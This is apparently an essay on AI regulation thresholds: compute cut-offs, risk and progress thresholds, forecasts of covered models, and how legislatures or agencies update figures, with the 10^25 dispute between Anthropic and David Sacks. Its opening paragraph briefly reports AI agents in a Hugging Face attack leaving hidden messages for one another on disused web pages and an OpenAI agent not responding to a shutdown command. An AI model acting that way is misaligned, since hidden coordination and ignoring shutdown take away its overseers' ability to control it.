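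As news outlets describe it, the draft requires a risk of serious harm, and a small incident can be evidence of that risk. Mowshowitz therefore goes too far in treating the limit as one that an incident must reach. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that several agents in the Hugging Face attack worked together and left messages for one another on disused web pages. It also reports that in one case an OpenAI agent did not respond to a shutdown command. A court could take such behaviour into account even if the damage was slight.

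A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability. The reported wording gives only a severity, so the court would still need to know how likely the larger harm had to be. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people within a month, and another has a 90% chance of killing 40. The expected number of deaths is 100 for the first and 36 for the second. The government could never block the second model if it posed no other danger, and it could block the first only if a judge decided that a 1% chance was a "foreseeable, imminent risk".

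A legislature could add a minimum probability, such as 1% within a year. Parties would then argue about whether the true figure was 0.5% or 2%, and for biological weapons no available data could settle the argument. Leaving the probability out avoids false precision, but the judge then has to interpret a standard rather than apply a number.

### A threshold based on expected progress

A company can also cross a threshold because of a forecast about its own research. AI systems now do part of the work of developing new AI systems, which could speed up progress and leave less time to prepare for every other danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold that the company crosses if "we observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation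 is responsible for much of the doubling.

In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. METR's estimate supports the forecast, but it covers a narrower set of abilities and uses a different baseline than Anthropic's policy.

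Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that relies only on observed progress. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend over at least three months. This corresponds to doubling the rate for a year, because both produce an extra 12 months of progress:

```
double the rate for 12 months:      (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months
five times the rate for 3 months:   (5 − 1) × 3  = 12 extra months
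```

The index used to measure progress combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 points a year, well short of five times. It is also about seven months more progress than the earlier trend would have produced in the same period.

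Outsiders can check such a calculation if they have the scores, but the result comes late. Mythos Preview could not help with the research that produced it, so the index could not reflect the model's own contribution. If progress is accelerating, a company that waits for the evidence will add safeguards after the acceleration has begun.

A threshold on expected progress allows earlier action, but it depends on the company's honesty and skill at forecasting. An outsider cannot tell from the filing whether another company with the same evidence would have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, since crossing the line brings scrutiny but rapid progress appeals to investors. A regulator could make forecasts easier to check by requiring the company to record the expected rate of progress, the evidence for it and the date by which the progress should be visible. If Anthropic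 recorded a forecast of a doubling by November 2027, for example, an evaluator could compare it with the results. A company that kept forecasting too little progress would then find it harder to rely on its own judgement.

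## How can a threshold keep up with changing technology?

A law can set its cut-off at a fixed number of training operations, but developers keep getting more capability from each operation and training larger models. The first trend is a reason to lower the cut-off, so that it still covers models of the same capability, while the second is a reason to raise it if the law is meant to cover only the largest models. A legislature therefore has to decide what the cut-off is for before deciding which way to move it.

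### Why a cut-off may have to fall or rise

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute can help with serious cyberattacks. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer can build an equally capable model a year later with a third of the compute. The threshold has to fall to keep covering models with that ability.

Another legislature might choose 10^26 because only the largest models exceed it. If the largest training runs grow fourfold every year, many models far smaller than the largest will soon exceed 10^26, and the cut-off will have to rise to keep covering only the largest.

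```
to keep covering the same capability:       c(t) = 10^26 / 3^t
to keep covering only the largest models:   c(t) = 10^26 × 4^t

t = years since the legislature chose the cut-off
```

| Years | Cut-off for the same capability (FLOP) | Cut-off for only the largest models (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 144 |
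| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1,728 |

Both rates are assumptions. The fourfold growth matches the historical trend that Heim and Koessler reported, but the efficiency rate is much less certain. Two people who agreed on 10^26 at the start would want thresholds that differ by a factor of 144 after two years, even if they agreed on every fact. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, one would correctly object that it missed dangerous models, and the other would correctly object that it covered ordinary ones.

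A falling cut-off should apply only to models trained after the change. A model trained two years ago with 2 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the new cut-off of 1.1 × 10^25, but its developer used older methods and would have needed 10^26 to reach the ability in question. It needs no new duties unless someone improves it with newer methods. When a cut-off rises, a model that was covered last year may no longer be covered, even though it can do everything it could do before.

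### How many models will exceed each cut-off?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various cut-offs by the end of 2028. They started with the total amount of computation that companies will use for AI. Training compute had grown 6.3-fold a year in the historical data, while another researcher's forecast, based on chip production and use, gave 3.4-fold growth for all AI computation. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective:

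```
(3 × 3.4 + 1 × 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1-fold growth a year
```

They assumed that companies would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest would go to running models, to experiments and to other work. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of all training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest, and they expected similar proportions in future.

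The number of models also depends on what share of the year's training compute the largest one uses. At most two models of that size can exist if each takes half of the compute, and at most 20 if each takes 5%. Kumar and Manning let this share vary between 5% and 50%, ran the calculation 1,000 times and counted the models above each cut-off. The table gives the median, with the range that contains 90% of the results in brackets.

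| Cut-off (FLOP) | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18 to 27) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

These totals include models from earlier years, but the number added each year also grows. The medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 to 2023, and their ranges contained every count in the data. This is a weak test because they built the method with data from 2017 to 2023. Later counts are a better test. By April 2025, Epoch AI had found about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, which is compatible with the median forecasts of 45 and seven for the end of that year.

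The evidence for 2026 is less favourable to the forecast. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26, whereas even the low end of the forecast is 12 by the end of the year. The firm's description is vague, and because developers keep most totals secret, public counts may be too low or too high. In December, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Anthropic's Claude models, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. If so, the forecast for 10^26 may be much too high.

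The forecasts also do not give the number of models that a particular law will cover. They include, for example, some models that are available only in China and would not fall under European rules. They leave out less prominent models, which are missing from the database that Kumar and Manning used, and versions that other companies have modified.

A growing number of covered models doesn't prove that a cut-off is too low. If 165 models in 2028 can do what worried legislators when they chose 10^25, the law is covering the models they meant to cover. The regulator will need more staff, though, and Kumar and Manning suggest combining extra capacity with lighter duties for less risky models. Their alternative is to narrow the law's scope, which makes more sense if legislators only wanted to cover frontier models.

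### Cut-offs that move by formula

A relative threshold compares each model with the largest one so far. In one version that Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model in the next three months that used at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% ranges that all fall between six and 35. Raising the cut-off to about a third of the largest model's compute would cover six to eight a year.

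This stability would help a regulator plan its work, but one company could change every other company's duties. Suppose the largest model took 10^27 FLOP, so the cut-off is 10^26 FLOP. If its developer then trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the cut-off rises to 10^27 FLOP. A rival training a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP no longer has any duties, although its model is no safer than before. Kumar and Manning accept that a relative threshold is preferable only if risk depends partly on how a model compares with the frontier.

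Developers would also need to know the cut-off before they trained a model, but the cut-off depends on a figure that the leading company may want to keep secret. If a regulator published a cut-off of exactly a tenth of the largest total, anyone could work out that total by multiplying by ten. Rounding the cut-off would hide the exact total, but the cut-off would then follow the formula less exactly.

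A formula that lowers the cut-off as algorithms improve needs a measure of that improvement. The EU can adjust its figure of 45 million platform users using population statistics, and Anthropic's proposed revenue cut-off would follow inflation, but no official statistic measures algorithmic efficiency. A legislature could instead write an assumed rate of improvement into the law, but any error in that rate would compound. If the law assumed a threefold gain each year and the true gain was twofold, after three years the cut-off would be less than a third of what it should be.

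A threshold could also use a measure that already reflects better algorithms, such as pre-training loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using it to set a speed limit for the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this loss. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

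| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule covering models with a loss below 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including capability scores measured after training. Regulators would not have to lower a cut-off based on such a score as algorithms improved, but a developer would not know whether its model was covered until after training it.

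### Who can change the number?

Without a formula, someone has to decide when to move the cut-off. Congress set the Dodd-Frank Act's $50 billion cut-off for banks in 2010 and did not raise it until 2018. If efficiency tripled every year, a compute cut-off meant to track one level of capability would have to fall by a factor of more than 6,500 over a gap that long.

#### The European Union

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments. Either body can block the change within three months, or six if the period is extended, and either can withdraw the Commission's power. This is quicker than amending the Act, and elected politicians keep a veto. But the figure was still 10^25 in December 2026, months after experts and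 governments had called for an update.

The article does not settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. It requires the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold. But thresholds should also "reflect the state of the art", which could be a reason to raise it.

The Commission can also keep the threshold where it is and designate individual models below it. Its scientific panel of independent experts can prompt this with a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the upper tier. Designation suits an unusual model, such as a small one that is exceptionally good at biology, but is less suitable when efficiency has improved across the industry. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that 53 models will have used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the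 end of 2026. If the cut-off were 10^26, a regulator that wanted to cover those models by designation could face 53 separate decisions, each open to dispute.

#### California

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend whether the legislature should update them. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify that they are covered. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature removed that power, so only a new statute can change the threshold.

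Leaving updates to the legislature protects developers from sudden changes but makes the law slow to adapt. If the department recommends a lower cut-off in January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after the governor signed SB 53. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could by then use about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when the law was signed.

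#### The FRONTIER Act and agency rulemaking

An agency that can make binding rules can update a threshold without waiting for the legislature. Charlie Bullock, quoted by thezvi, describes rulemaking powers as "very strong" in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft bill. Yet Anthropic's June framework recommends that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and suggests that rulemaking could help keep guidance current. It adds that such authority needs procedural, judicial and structural safeguards.

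Critics of the FRONTIER Act see this flexibility as a danger. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, describes an early analysis by someone who had asked an AI model about the bill. That person accepted that the bill would not end open-source development, but still condemned it because "the regulator could move the thresholds". On this view, an official who wanted to restrict open-source models could lower the cut-off until it covered them.

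The concern is reasonable even if that scenario is unlikely, because so few companies train the largest models that a small change to the threshold could target one of them. An Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the Secretary, would enforce the FRONTIER Act. Bullock's worry about a hostile president therefore applies to rulemaking as well as to emergency powers. An official friendly to a company could instead raise the cut-off just above its latest model.

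A legislature could limit this discretion and still let the agency change the threshold quickly. For example, it could let the agency choose any cut-off between 10^25 and 10^26, but require published evidence and six months' notice. The old cut-off would still apply to training runs that had already begun. Developers could plan for the strictest permitted cut-off, and a court could overturn a change unsupported by evidence.

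#### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a threshold, but how well it works depends on what happens if they do nothing. If a cut-off of 10^26 lapses, nobody is covered, so companies that dislike the law have a reason to delay its renewal. If the cut-off instead falls automatically to 10^25, the same companies have a reason to produce evidence for a higher figure. The EU's arrangement puts much less pressure on legislators. Its 10^25 figure doesn't expire, and the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts for five years but renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

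The table compares these ways of updating a cut-off.

| Method | Speed | Certainty for developers | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute after an annual review | A year or more | High between changes | Legislature decides |
| EU delegated act | Months, once the Commission acts | Fairly high, with a waiting period | Parliament and governments can block it |
| Designation of single models | Fast for one model, slow for many | Low for models below the cut-off | Commission decides each case |
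| Agency rulemaking | Depends on procedure and court challenges | Depends on limits and notice | Agency decides within its powers |
| Automatic formula | Immediate | High only if developers can see the inputs | Legislature decides once |
| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Low as the date approaches | Legislature has to act or accept the default |

The most practical approach seems to be adjusting dollar thresholds by a formula and giving an official limited power to change compute thresholds by rule. A formula suits dollar thresholds because inflation is easy to measure and hardly anyone disputes the figure. Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure and estimates of it are disputed, so an official has to judge the evidence, and the limits on the official's power matter more than they would for a routine adjustment.

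### The dispute over 10^25

In the last three months of 2026, Anthropic and David Sacks disagreed publicly over whether a federal law should use a cut-off of 10²⁵ FLOPs. On 17 October, after Politico reported on Anthropic's draft bill, Sacks asked on X, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.

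He had made a similar complaint in September about the evaluators that leading companies wanted the government to rely on. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending they needed evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". In his view, the two companies were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission.

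Sacks returned to the cut-off on 30 November. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, which makes a cut-off of 10^25 look outdated. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it takes about 3.3 years to rise from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, so the largest runs would have used about 10^25 in the summer of 2023. Kumar and Manning's data show only four models above 10^25 at the end of that year. So if the purpose is to cover only the largest models, Sacks has a good case for a higher threshold.

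Anthropic's framework would cover models "when they have strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", and the company thinks the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall. On 4 December, McCandlish argued that a compute cut-off of 10^26 alone could miss powerful models, because much recent progress had come from better algorithms. He said that Anthropic had seen 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026.

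Efficiency gains alone would not explain a change this large at the threefold annual rate assumed earlier. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, nine months before the framework. In those nine months, gains at that rate would lower the cut-off to about 4.4 × 10^25, not to 10^25. Either efficiency rose much faster, or Anthropic now thinks that 10^26 was too high from the start or that less capable models also need oversight. Published totals from several developers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

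McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 cut-off had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, according to ITHome. This claim is harder to accept because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and McCandlish says that Anthropic does not have other developers' training figures. California's definition of a reportable incident could also have excluded the attack, however much compute was used to train the model.

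McCandlish responds to the charge that a 10^25 threshold favours rich companies by arguing that it may affect Anthropic more than most, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. This makes the proposal look less self-serving, but the same duties could still be a heavier burden for a rival with a twentieth of Anthropic's revenue.

The proposal's financial tests protect companies much smaller than that. The draft bill probably keeps these tests, since Anthony Cimino of Anthropic says it translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If it does, Sacks's prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. The prediction could become more accurate over time, though, because training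 a model with 10^25 FLOP will get cheaper and AI revenue can grow much faster than the $500 million revenue cut-off, which would rise with inflation. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that tripled every year would pass the cut-off within two years, although few people would consider it small by then.

Anthropic's position mixes the two aims, since its compute cut-off follows capability while its financial tests pick out very large developers. The principles in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, also mix them. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the principles are meant for companies with capabilities at or near the frontier, but that one would make safety standards depend on what a model can do.

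If Congress wants to cover models that reach a certain level of capability, Sacks would have to show that models trained with 10^25 FLOP cannot do serious harm to justify raising the compute cut-off. If Congress wants to cover only the frontier, a higher compute cut-off may miss some frontier models. Sacks counts Anthropic as one of two frontier companies, but most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A higher revenue or spending cut-off would exempt the smaller companies he is worried about and still cover Anthropic's models.
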